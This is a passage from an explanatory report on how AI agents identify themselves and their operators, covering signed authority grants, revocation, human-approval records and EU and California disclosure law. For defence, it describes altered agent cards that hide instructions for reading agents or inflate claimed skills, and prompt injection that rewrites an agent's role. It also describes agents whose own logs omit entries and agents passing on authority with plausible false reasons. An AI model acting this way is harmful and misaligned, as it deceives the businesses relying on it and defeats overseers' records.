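Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 caught every bad card but also flagged nearly half of the good ones, which would make them useless as automatic gatekeepers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which isn't in the table, also caught every bad card but flagged 28.4% of the good ones. Even GPT-5.5, which agreed best with the human reviewers, was wrong about 14 of the 39 cards it flagged.

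Because 28 bad cards are too few for a detailed test, the researchers took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of attack on their list. Some alterations hid instructions for the agent reading the card, some exaggerated the skills of the agent being described, and others disguised text with lookalike letters. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, detected 33.7% of the altered cards.

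On another 260 cards, which an AI had written from scratch, detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Boasts meant to win a higher ranking were harder to detect than open instructions, which is unsurprising because honest advertising also contains boasts. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 57% of the boasts and 97% of the instructions.

The best models' results are encouraging, but the attacks came from the researchers' own list, and real attackers would adapt to the detector. The study also didn't measure how often a deceptive card would have misled a working agent. Reading the card more closely won't always help, because a fraudster could copy the supplier's genuine card and change little besides the domain. A correctly signed card can still contain false claims, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress, so a cautious reader needs to check both the signature and the content.

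### The agent:// proposal

A2A identifies an agent by the web location of its card. Rodriguez (2026) objects in *Agent Identity URI Scheme* that the agent's identity then changes whenever a company moves the agent to another server, which breaks references and confuses old records. Rodriguez proposes a permanent identifier instead. The identifier for Northmill's agent might begin agent://northmill.example/payables/prepare/ and end with a long code unique to that agent. The domain shows who vouches for the agent, and the words after it describe what the agent does.

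Northmill would sign a statement about the agent, called an attestation, that includes an expiry date, and would publish its public key on its website. The supplier's software would fetch the key once and store it, so it could check the signature, the expiry date and whether the attestation belongs to this identifier without contacting Northmill each time. Unlike a DMARC pass, a successful check would identify one agent.

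If Northmill gives the agent a different kind of work, the description in the identifier changes and the agent counts as a new one. This prevents an old identifier from covering new activities, but an auditor who searches for the old identifier will miss the agent's later work unless Northmill has recorded the link between the two identifiers.

The identifier relies entirely on Northmill to vouch for its agents. A fraudster who registers northmill-payments.example can vouch for agents there, and every check will pass. A fraudster with Northmill's stolen signing key could invent agents under Northmill's real domain until Northmill revoked the key, but not under any other company's domain.

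Rodriguez tested whether the naming system works, but not whether it resists attack or helps readers. All 369 tools from five agent frameworks fit the format. In a simulation with 10,000 registered agents, searches returned exactly the right agents, which Rodriguez says was expected because the simulation also generated the correct answers.

### Registries that bind a key to an operator

A registry lets someone other than the operator vouch for the agent. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), the agent's software creates a pair of keys and sends the public key to a registry, along with the agent's name and description. The registry validates the request, adds its own ending to the name, and records the name, key and software version together. It publishes the result in the DNS and adds an entry to a transparency log, a public record in which later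 changes are visible. A central authority decides which registries may take part.

*MAGIQ* (2026) adds the user's signature on the agent's public key. A provider checks the signature, stores the agent under the user's name and signs the record. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", entities through which AI agents would do business. The registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, so a business partner could check an agent's signed credentials in milliseconds.

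A reader may want to identify parties other than the operator. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the software, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. If Northmill had bought its payables agent from a software company, the supplier could tell that company from Northmill. An attacker who broke into Northmill's systems also couldn't pass off altered software as the developer's. The paper describes a design and gives no results from using it.

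A registry entry is only as reliable as the check behind it. If the registry confirms only that an applicant controls a domain, the owner of a lookalike domain will qualify. If it requires proof of legal identity, a fraudster needs false papers or someone willing to register the agent in their own name. An organisation's staff can also admit a malicious agent, as in the BluePhishing demonstration.

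Many organisations couldn't yet register their agents individually. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If Northmill's three agents shared a key, no registry could show which one had used it.

### The privacy of operators

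Naming the operator does little harm to Northmill, whose name is already on its invoices, but it could do more to someone who runs an agent from home. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform and trading partner their agents deal with, because companies can exploit that information. Privacy matters for employees too. If every email from the payables agent named Dana as the person responsible, fraudsters would know whom to target. Chuang and Gustafsson's proposal allows a shared address, such as payables-owner@northmill.example, which would avoid this.

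Hiding an agent's name may not be enough, because a permanent identifier lets others track the agent from place to place. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) raises this objection to A2A cards, which also reveal all of an agent's skills to anyone who looks. It proposes a card that lets the agent disclose only selected parts.

He and colleagues describe a Chinese state system that gives agents pseudonymous addresses. Two government bodies each hold half of the information needed to trace an agent:

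| Party | What it knows |
| --- | --- |
| Websites and trading partners | The agent's identifier |
| State Information Center | Which pseudonym belongs to the agent |
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person is behind the pseudonym |

A person proves their identity once, then links each agent by registering its public key. To find the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel two bodies separately to disclose information. The agent has to sign its requests to services that require accountability, because otherwise nobody could prove which agent had acted. More frequent signing makes more actions traceable, but it also lets a service link more of the agent's activity together.

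Both bodies belong to the same state, and He et al. concede that no mathematical barrier prevents the government from improperly combining the two halves. They say only that doing so would leave a record at both agencies. They also accept that a trace may end at a stand-in rather than the person responsible. They think the choice of system should depend on whether operators have more to fear from companies or from the state. That makes the design hard to recommend where courts can't restrain the government.

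Staff of organisations involved in the system, including the State Information Center, wrote the paper, which reports no results from the system's use. The system was due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026.

Tracing the operator through a legal process would also have been too slow for Shambaugh, who needed someone to take down the agent's post within hours. An address that forwarded complaints to the operator without revealing the operator's name would have been enough, provided that the operator read them.

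## Role and status: what the agent may do, and whether that still holds

Once the checks on the address succeed, the bookkeeper knows that a message comes from Northmill. She still doesn't know whether Northmill allows its payables agent to change payment terms, or whether it shut the agent off last week. The first question is about the agent's role and the second is about its status.

### Three meanings of "role"

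| Meaning | At Northmill | Who decides it | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job title | "Senior Payables Specialist" | Whoever names the agent | Nothing |
| Function in a workflow | Receives invoice records and prepares payments | Whoever sets up the agents | At best, what the agent did in the past |
| Granted authority | May prepare payments but not approve them | Northmill, through Dana | Whether a request falls within the grant |

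A grander title may make readers trust an agent more, but it doesn't change what the agent may do. The agent's function isn't a firm limit either because, according to Otsuka and colleagues, prompt injection can change the prompt that defines its role. An agent card lists only the skills that the operator claims for the agent. Unlike these, granted authority can be traced through a signed document to a person or organisation.

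*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of what can happen without such a document. A diagnostic agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't mention its limits. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it every record, including a video the agent can't process. The agent makes its diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks.

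Good records list an agent's role separately from what it may do. A sample record in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) puts the role, "support-tier-2", on its own line. Other lines list three permitted actions, the customer and region they apply to, an expiry time and the policy behind them.

### A signed grant for the payables agent

South and colleagues call their version of a grant a delegation token. The person giving the authority signs the token, which refers to that person's identity record and the agent's. It can contain limits, an expiry date and an address where software can check whether the token has been revoked.

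Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, adds detailed rules for actions. The agent may perform some alone, needs a person's confirmation for others, and may not perform the rest. Anything the grant doesn't mention is also forbidden. A grant for Northmill's agent could look like this:

| Part of the grant | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who gives the authority | Northmill Ltd, signed by Dana as finance manager |
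| Which agent receives it | payables@northmill.example, identified by its public key |
| Allowed alone | Prepare payments of up to 25,000 euros to accounts in the supplier file |
| Allowed after confirmation | Prepare payments of up to 25,000 euros to any other account |
| Forbidden | Approve or release payments, or edit the supplier file |
| Total limit | 300,000 euros in prepared payments |
| Passing authority on | One step down, with equal or tighter limits |
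| Valid | 1 to 31 December 2026 |
| Status | Address of Northmill's status service |

Software between the agent and the payment system checks each action against the permissions the agent was granted. Racioppi's design does this with fixed rules instead of a language model, so a persuasive message can't get an unauthorized action approved.

The request for 18,400 euros is below the limit, but Dana has to confirm it because the account is new. Racioppi wants the reviewer to see the relevant rule beside the proposed action. Dana's screen would then show that the account isn't in the supplier file, which the original request left out. This works only because somebody at Northmill thought of the rule beforehand. It would also fail if an agent could add the account to the file first, which is why the grant forbids that.

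Racioppi stresses that a grant limits authority but doesn't replace judgement. If a colleague had already entered the fraudster's account in the supplier file, the request would satisfy every rule. The system is also unfinished, and the paper includes a plan for testing it but no results.

Ordinary permissions are much cruder. Many services use OAuth, the standard behind requests such as "Allow this app to read your calendar?". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission such as "files.read" doesn't specify the task, the relevant documents or who may receive them. Permissions can also be harmful when combined. In an example from *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent is allowed to read documents and send email, and its permissions don't stop it from emailing confidential documents to an outsider.

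Dana would find it easier to write the grant in plain language, but "pay the usual suppliers" doesn't specify which suppliers the software may pay. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such instructions into fixed rules, which the user then corrects and approves.

Companies are already developing standards of this kind for purchases. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it is giving its protocol to the alliance, an industry association for open standards. Kaushik, the association's chief technology officer, describes the protocol's "mandates" as signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group.

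### Authority in a chain of agents

Suppose the payables agent passes small invoices to a sub-agent. It signs a second grant that lets the sub-agent prepare payments of up to 2,000 euros until 17:00 that day. Each grant in a chain may keep or narrow the authority granted above it, but never widen it. Racioppi applies this rule to confirmation too, so if the payables agent needs Dana's confirmation for an action, its sub-agent does as well.

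To check a request from the sub-agent, the payment system follows the steps in *AGENTCAP* (2026), starting with the last grant and working back to Northmill. At each grant, it checks the signature, compares the limits with those of the grant above and confirms that the grant hasn't been revoked. It then checks the signature on the original grant. It doesn't rely on stored results from earlier checks. Finally, it compares the request with the sub-agent's own grant.

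| The sub-agent's request | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare 1,500 euros at 15:00 | Accept | Both grants allow it |
| Prepare 18,400 euros at 15:00 | Refuse | The payables agent could do this, but the sub-agent's limit is 2,000 euros |
| Prepare 30,000 euros, using a second grant that allows 40,000 | Refuse | The payables agent can't give away more than its own 25,000 |
| Approve 1,500 euros | Refuse | Neither grant allows approval |
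| Prepare 1,500 euros at 18:00 | Refuse | The second grant has expired |

The problem in the third row is the hardest to catch because the request fits the grant that comes with it. Only a comparison with Northmill's original grant reveals the problem.

*AIP* (2026) proposes a protocol for delegation chains. It allows three delegations by default, requires a written reason for each, and suggests that authority granted to temporary sub-agents expire within minutes. The written reasons help investigators later, but an agent that passes on authority improperly can also write a plausible reason for doing so.

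Enforcing a total limit takes more than checking each grant against the one above it. If the payables agent gave five sub-agents 100,000 euros each, every grant would be below the agent's own 300,000 limit, but together they would allow 500,000. In *The Agent Operating System*, a new grant can't exceed what remains of the budget above it, so a fourth sub-agent would get nothing. This requires someone to keep a reliable running total. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design question.

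Narrowing permissions doesn't guarantee that they are chosen sensibly either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a language model may choose which permissions to pass on, and cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding them.

Few recipients could run these checks today. An OAuth extension can record the chain of agents acting for a user, but *Bounded Agents* explains that this doesn't narrow the authority at each step. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for verifying a long chain back to a person. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so the supplier's software might not be able to tell whether "handle invoices" is narrower than "prepare payments".

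When agents can't verify the chain of authorisation behind a request, they tend to trust what the previous agent tells them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. When the coordinating agent writes "Prepare payment", the payables agent should check what it has been authorised to do before it acts.

### The life cycle of an agent's authority

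| Status | What it means for the payables agent | How to treat a new request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | Northmill has recorded the agent but not put its grant into force | Refuse it |
| Active | The grant is in force | Compare it with the grant |
| Suspended | Northmill has paused the grant, perhaps to investigate strange messages | Hold it |
| Revoked | Northmill has withdrawn the grant | Refuse it |
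| Replaced | Another agent has taken over the work | Refuse it, and check the new agent separately |

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for networks of agents, distinguishes reactivating a suspended agent from issuing a new credential after revocation. It also requires a record of each status change, including the old and new status, the time and the reason.

If a request from a revoked agent is already waiting for Dana, she needs to know why Northmill revoked the agent. Suppose the agent sent the request at 08:30, Northmill revoked the agent at 09:00, and Dana opens the request at 10:00. She can treat it normally if Northmill was only retiring old software, but she should reject it if an attacker had taken over the agent.

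A change in an agent's status should also apply to its sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a failure in which somebody terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. In *xChk* (2026), deleting an agent also revokes its descendants and the keys they use to log in.

Northmill may still be responsible for what a revoked agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, revocation ends the agent's actual authority, but a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and haven't heard of the revocation. If the agent accepts a supplier's higher price at 11:00, Northmill might have to pay it. Northmill therefore has its own reason to announce the revocation quickly.

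### How software looks up the status

A valid signature and a future expiry date show that Northmill issued the grant and meant it to last until that date. As *Provable Authority* (2026) points out, they don't show whether Northmill has since revoked it. To find out, the supplier's software sends the grant's identifier to the status address in the grant and receives a signed answer. It should first check that Northmill signed the grant, because a fraudster with a lookalike domain can run a status service that reports every fake agent as active.

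Software has three common ways to check whether a grant is still valid. It can make a live query, download a revocation list (the identifiers of withdrawn grants), or rely on the expiry date alone.

| | Expiry date | Revocation list | Live query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How soon a revocation takes effect | When the grant expires | When the reader's software downloads a new list | At the next query |
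| What the status service learns about the reader | Nothing | That somebody downloaded the list | Which agent the reader is checking, and when |
| If the service is down | Existing grants still work until they expire, but the agent can't renew them | The last copy still works but becomes outdated | The reader gets no answer |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for internet standards, favours credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, partly because they reduce the need for a separate revocation system. If a grant lasted five minutes, Northmill could let it expire instead of revoking it. But an outage of the renewal service would also stop every honest agent within five minutes.

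In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) also propose credentials that last under five minutes, and they expect revocation to take less than a second. Expiry alone can't achieve that, since a credential revoked just after renewal would remain valid for nearly five minutes. Their design also includes revocation lists, but readers would have to fetch these almost constantly.

Raskar and colleagues also worry about privacy, because lookups can reveal who is interested in which agent. If the supplier's software queries Northmill whenever the bookkeeper opens a message, Northmill can see when she reads her mail. Raskar and colleagues suggest a second lookup route through an outside host, which hides the reader's identity but adds 30 to 60 milliseconds, too short a delay to bother a person reading an invoice.

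When the status service is down, the reader's software has to choose between refusing genuine requests and accepting unchecked ones. Racioppi's system refuses requests once its revocation data is older than a set limit. That is the better choice for payments, because otherwise an attacker who controls a revoked agent could get its requests accepted by disabling the status service.

Northmill could also notify readers of a revocation without waiting for them to ask. Kasselman and colleagues require software that receives such a notice to stop using stored permissions that are no longer valid. A notice may never arrive, so the stored answers still need a time limit.

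### How long a stale answer lasts

Software often stores an agent's status so that it doesn't have to look it up for every message. Suppose the supplier's software looks up the payables agent at 08:59 and stores "active". Northmill revokes the agent at 09:00, but an attacker keeps using it to send 20 messages an hour.

If the software keeps answers for six hours, it will treat the agent as active until 14:59. That is 5 hours and 59 minutes after the revocation, long enough for about 120 messages. If it keeps answers for 15 minutes, it will treat the agent as active only until 09:14, long enough for about 5 messages.

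| Lifetime of a stored answer | "Active" until | Messages after revocation | Lookups per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 14:59 | About 120 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 09:14 | About 5 | Up to 96 |
| None (a live query for each message) | 09:00 | 0 | 480 |

These are almost the worst cases, because the revocation comes one minute after the lookup. If it came at a random moment, the stale answer would last half as long on average, or about 60 messages for the longer lifetime and 2 or 3 for the shorter one. *Beyond DNS* uses both lifetimes to limit how long software may store an agent's network location. A status answer needs stricter limits than a location does, because an outdated location usually causes only a failed connection.

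The calculation also starts only when Northmill acts. If the attacker took over the agent at 07:00 and nobody noticed for two hours, the agent sent 40 messages while its official status was still "active", and no status check could have stopped them.

*Provable Authority* bases the maximum age of a status answer on the risk of the decision that depends on it. The bookkeeper's software could accept a six-hour-old answer for a note confirming that an invoice has arrived, but check again before she acts on a change to a bank account. *OpenAgenet* requires a status result to include its source and the time of observation. "Active, checked at 08:59" would at least show a reader at noon that the answer is three hours old.

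Even a live query leaves a small gap, because Northmill could revoke the agent between the payment system's check and the transfer. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) explains that closing such a gap requires the check and the action to form a single step that nothing can interrupt. A payment system can work this way, but Dana might read "active" and decide five minutes later, so the system should check again when she clicks "Approve".

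### Whether a person reviewed the message

An active agent acting within its authority can send a message that nobody has reviewed. Whether a message was reviewed is therefore a fact about that message, separate from the agent's role and status.

| Claim | Good evidence | How it can be false | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sent automatically" | A complete approval log with no entry for this message | Somebody wrote or approved it outside the logged system and blames the agent | Whether a person gave the agent the wording beforehand |
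| "Read by a person" | A record, kept outside the agent, that a signed-in person opened this version | The agent writes the record itself, or software opens the message | Whether the person paid attention |
| "Approved by Dana" | Dana's signature on the exact content, made before sending | The agent adds the words, or changes the message after she approves | What Dana understood |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) checks a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" against records invented for teaching. For one email, the authorisation server, which issues permissions, recorded that a signed-in user approved the recipient and the attachment. The mail gateway recorded delivering the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. The agent's log agrees with both records, so three separately written records support the claim.

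For a second email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The server has no record of approval, so if the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. For a third email, a storage fault has destroyed the server's log, so nobody can tell whether it was approved. Zhao would report that case as undecidable and name the missing record.

Kasselman and colleagues likewise require software to tie an on-screen confirmation to a permission from the authorisation server before the confirmation counts. Current products do not meet this requirement. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten systems for running agents and found none that produces an approval record an outsider can verify.

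Signing the agent's own log wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent can leave things out before anyone signs. In an experiment Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a stronger form of approval. A separate program signs each action and marks whether the action is within the agent's grant and whether a person approved it specifically. To approve an action, the person signs a fingerprint of it with a passkey, the kind of key used to log in without a password. If the agent then changed the account number, Dana's signature would no longer match. Ganesan hasn't yet built the full system, and it would protect only what Dana sees in the summary. If the summary doesn't mention that the account is new, she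 can give a valid signature without knowing that it is.

The time of approval also matters. Racioppi allows a person to approve an action after the system has blocked or paused it, and records the approval as a new entry without changing the old one. A message that Dana approves the day after it was sent was still unreviewed when the supplier read it.

A person can also approve many items at once. Zhao accepts batch approval if the record lists what is in the batch, partly because approving items one by one may invite automation bias. But if Dana opens only three invoices and approves forty payments together, "Approved by Dana" is true of all forty. "Approved by Dana at 16:20 in a batch of 40" would give the reader a better idea of how closely she checked each payment.

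## What the law requires an agent to disclose

Northmill is free to show a message's address, role, status and review state, but the law requires much less. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. One part requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and another requires a mark on AI-generated content. California has several narrower laws.

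### Who has to tell whom

The first duty in the current text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, applies to providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. Providers can leave out the notice if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

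A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. If Northmill built its payables agent in-house, Northmill is the provider. If it bought the agent from a software company and uses it unchanged, that company is the provider and has to make sure the agent identifies itself, even though only Northmill decides whom the agent writes to. Northmill would then be a "deployer", whose duties under Article 50 cover other matters, such as deepfakes and emotion recognition.

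The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a proper notice. They came out 13 days before the duty began and aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Applied to an email from the payables agent to the supplier's bookkeeper, they give these results:

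| Notice | Enough by itself? |
| --- | --- |
| A label at the top: "An AI agent wrote this email" | Yes |
| "Your Northmill assistant" | No, because the assistant could be a person |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No, because it describes the technology and not who is writing |
| A clause in Northmill's terms and conditions | No, because few people read them |
| A hidden email field | No, because the bookkeeper can't see it |

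The last row means that the "Agent-of" field proposed by Chuang and Gustafsson would satisfy this duty only if mail programs displayed it.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but it has to reach each person. If the bookkeeper goes on holiday and a colleague takes over the correspondence, the colleague needs a notice too. The guidelines expect reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, and where people need to keep control over an agent's actions. An agent must also identify itself when somebody asks what it is or seems confused about it.

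The exception for obvious cases is narrow. According to the European Commission, an average member of the audience should have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with AI. But one of its examples is an internal assistant for trained staff, including procurement staff, who know they are using AI. Dana fits that description, so the payables agent probably doesn't have to tell her it is an AI. The exception might not cover a temporary replacement who had never heard of the agent.

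### Agents that write to third parties

Article 50 doesn't mention agents, but the final guidelines do. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, the agent must identify itself whenever that is reasonably likely. Conventus Law argued that an earlier draft, which took the same approach, went further than the Act because agents would have to identify themselves wherever contact with a person was plausible, not only where it was certain.

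The guidelines also require an agent to tell outsiders, as well as its user, whom it is acting for. The email to the bookkeeper would then begin with something like "An AI agent acting for Northmill Ltd wrote this message." A software company can't write that sentence in advance for every customer, so it would have to provide a setting for the name, and Northmill would have to fill it in correctly.

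MJ Rathbun and Tenner both presented themselves as AIs without naming their operators, so they would have met the wording of Article 50 but not this addition. The addition appears only in the guidelines, so a court could still decide that the Act doesn't require it.

The person an agent acts for isn't always its operator. If Northmill hired an accounting firm and the firm's agent wrote to suppliers, the notice would name Northmill. But the firm would be running the agent and would be the first to know if something went wrong with it.

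Two kinds of message may need no notice. The first is a one-way message, because the Act covers interaction, which the guidelines define as a two-way exchange. If the agent only sent payment confirmations and couldn't process replies, it might fall outside the rule. The second is an email that the agent drafts but Dana properly reviews and sends herself, because the bookkeeper is then dealing with Dana. It isn't enough that somebody could have reviewed the email.

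If every company complied, an unlabeled email from Northmill would suggest that a person had read it before it went out. The bookkeeper can't rely on this, because a fraudster's agent could leave out the label to make it seem that a person had read its email.

The guideline most relevant to Dana is that an agent should identify itself to its own user again at key steps such as authorisation, including when it relies on output from other AI systems. Dana's approval is such a step, but the agent would have to identify only itself, not the reading agent or the email that the account number came from. If the exception for trained staff applies to her, even this reminder is probably unnecessary.

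Article 50 does not require providers to make their agents disclose what they are authorised to do. The European Commission suggests that agents could disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, for example through the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold signed statements about an agent's authority. This could show the bookkeeper the agent's role.

### The separate duty to mark content

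The second paragraph of Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, and to make a way to detect those marks available. The bookkeeper could run the text of an email through a detection tool and learn that an AI had generated it, but only if she thought to check.

The payables agent's email to the supplier needs such a mark. Its request to Dana may not, because the guidelines exempt some technical output that only a limited group of staff will see and that won't leave the company. They also exempt very short output, such as single words and labels on a screen.

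The mark wouldn't help either reader trace the account number. The European Commission says the mark concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and that marking shouldn't involve processing information about the creator. Providers don't have to record the content's full history either. The guidelines also exclude internal systems that extract and structure data without summarising it. The reading agent does roughly this when it turns the supplier's email into a record, so the marking duty probably doesn't cover the step where Northmill loses the most important fact.

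The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to mark their output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that this grace period never covered the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

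The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to show that they mark and label content properly. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The code has one section on marking and another on labelling deepfakes and certain published texts. Neither covers telling people that they are interacting with an AI, so a company's signature is not evidence that its agents disclose that they are AI.

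### Enforcement in the EU

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office oversees some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model. Anyone can complain to an authority, so the bookkeeper could report an agent that had hidden that it was an AI.

The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. If Northmill counted as one and had a turnover of 20 million euros, its maximum fine would be 600,000 euros. The authorities have had their powers only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), so there has been little time for cases to accumulate.

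These penalties can influence Northmill and its software supplier because both can be identified and found. They will do little about an anonymous operator until somebody finds out who that is, and a fraudster who is already breaking the law has no reason to fear a fine for a missing label.

### California's narrower rules

According to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), California's bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under this law.

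This law wouldn't apply to an honest, unlabeled email in which Northmill's agent asks a supplier to confirm a bank account, because Northmill isn't trying to deceive anyone. The law probably wouldn't apply even if the agent pretended to be a person when asking, because it would be neither selling anything nor seeking votes.

AB 410, a bill to widen the law, would have required bots to identify themselves in their first message and answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

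A second law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots. The governor signed it in October 2025. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for human. The law doesn't cover a payables agent, because that agent isn't a companion.

In September 2026 California added a law on customer-service chatbots, which should take effect on 1 January 2027. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as a human, and they must disclose what it is if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under this law.

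The law also requires these businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or to offer an appointment within one business day. This may be more useful than the label, which only warns customers that they might have reason to doubt what a chatbot has said, because they can ask an employee about it. But the law excludes channels reserved for employees or for communication between businesses, so it wouldn't help Dana or the bookkeeper even if Northmill were large enough to be covered.

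The next table compares the rules when both readers are in the EU (the first three rows) and when both are in California (the remaining rows).

| Rule | What the reader must be able to learn | Request to Dana | Email to the supplier's bookkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 50, notice | That it is an AI | Probably exempt as obvious | Applies |
| Commission's guidelines on agents | That it is an AI, and for whom it acts | Probably exempt as obvious | Apply, but aren't binding |
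| Article 50, marking | That an AI generated the text, if the reader checks | May be exempt as internal | Applies |
| California's bot law | That it is a bot, if hiding this would serve to deceive | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California's companion-chatbot law | That it is artificial, if this is unclear | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California's customer-service law, from 2027 | That it is artificial, if this is unclear | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

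None of these rules requires an agent to state its role or status.

### Whether a simple duty is enough

A software company can add a one-sentence notice to an agent's messages at almost no cost, and an inspector can check for it by writing to the agent. Many people also want to know whether a person is writing to them, whatever the message says, which they can learn from the notice. Readers might ignore a longer notice, because they learn to skip text they see every day. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness".

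The Commission also expects the notice to help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. This is more doubtful, and an experiment has tested it with an Article 50-style notice. True and false requests carry the same label, so a label that makes the bookkeeper more suspicious of AI in general may lead her to reject genuine requests too. Dana already knows that an AI prepared her request, so she gains nothing from the label.

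A fraudster can also copy the fuller notice, "An AI agent acting for Northmill Ltd wrote this message", so the bookkeeper would still need to check the address.

Some of the missing facts are easier to require by law than others. Status can change after the agent sends the message, so a law would have to require a lookup service rather than a written notice. Role is easier to cover with a notice. A line such as "This agent cannot confirm changes to bank details" would be short and useful, although an inspector would need to see the agent's permissions to check that it was true.

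Requiring an agent to disclose its operator's name would be the simplest addition to the binding text of Article 50, and this omission is the hardest to defend. California has a comparable rule for automatic dialling devices. Before a device plays a recorded message, a person must give the name, address and telephone number of the business behind the call and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A law could let someone who runs an agent from home give a forwarding address instead of a name.

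## What an AI label changes in the reader

A notice that an AI wrote the email could affect whether the supplier's bookkeeper believes it, what she thinks of Northmill, and whether she confirms the account. Researchers have measured all three, though rarely in the same experiment. In the largest experiments with persuasive text and chat, the bare notice that Article 50 requires had little or no effect on belief, while notices that revealed the AI's goal had a much larger effect. Senders who disclose that they used AI also tend to lose some trust, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

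### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another that a policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

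Support rose by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, it rose 0.11 points more than with no label and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. Most people who saw the AI label therefore believed it and changed their minds anyway. Older participants were a partial exception, since the message persuaded them about 3 points less when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written.

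The experiment's design made the messages more likely to persuade. In their 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues report that they chose policies on which few people have firm views, told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements, and corrected its factual errors by hand. Readers have no particular reason to discount an accurate message, so the result can't show whether a label would protect them from a false one. The word "expert" may also have offset any dislike of AI.

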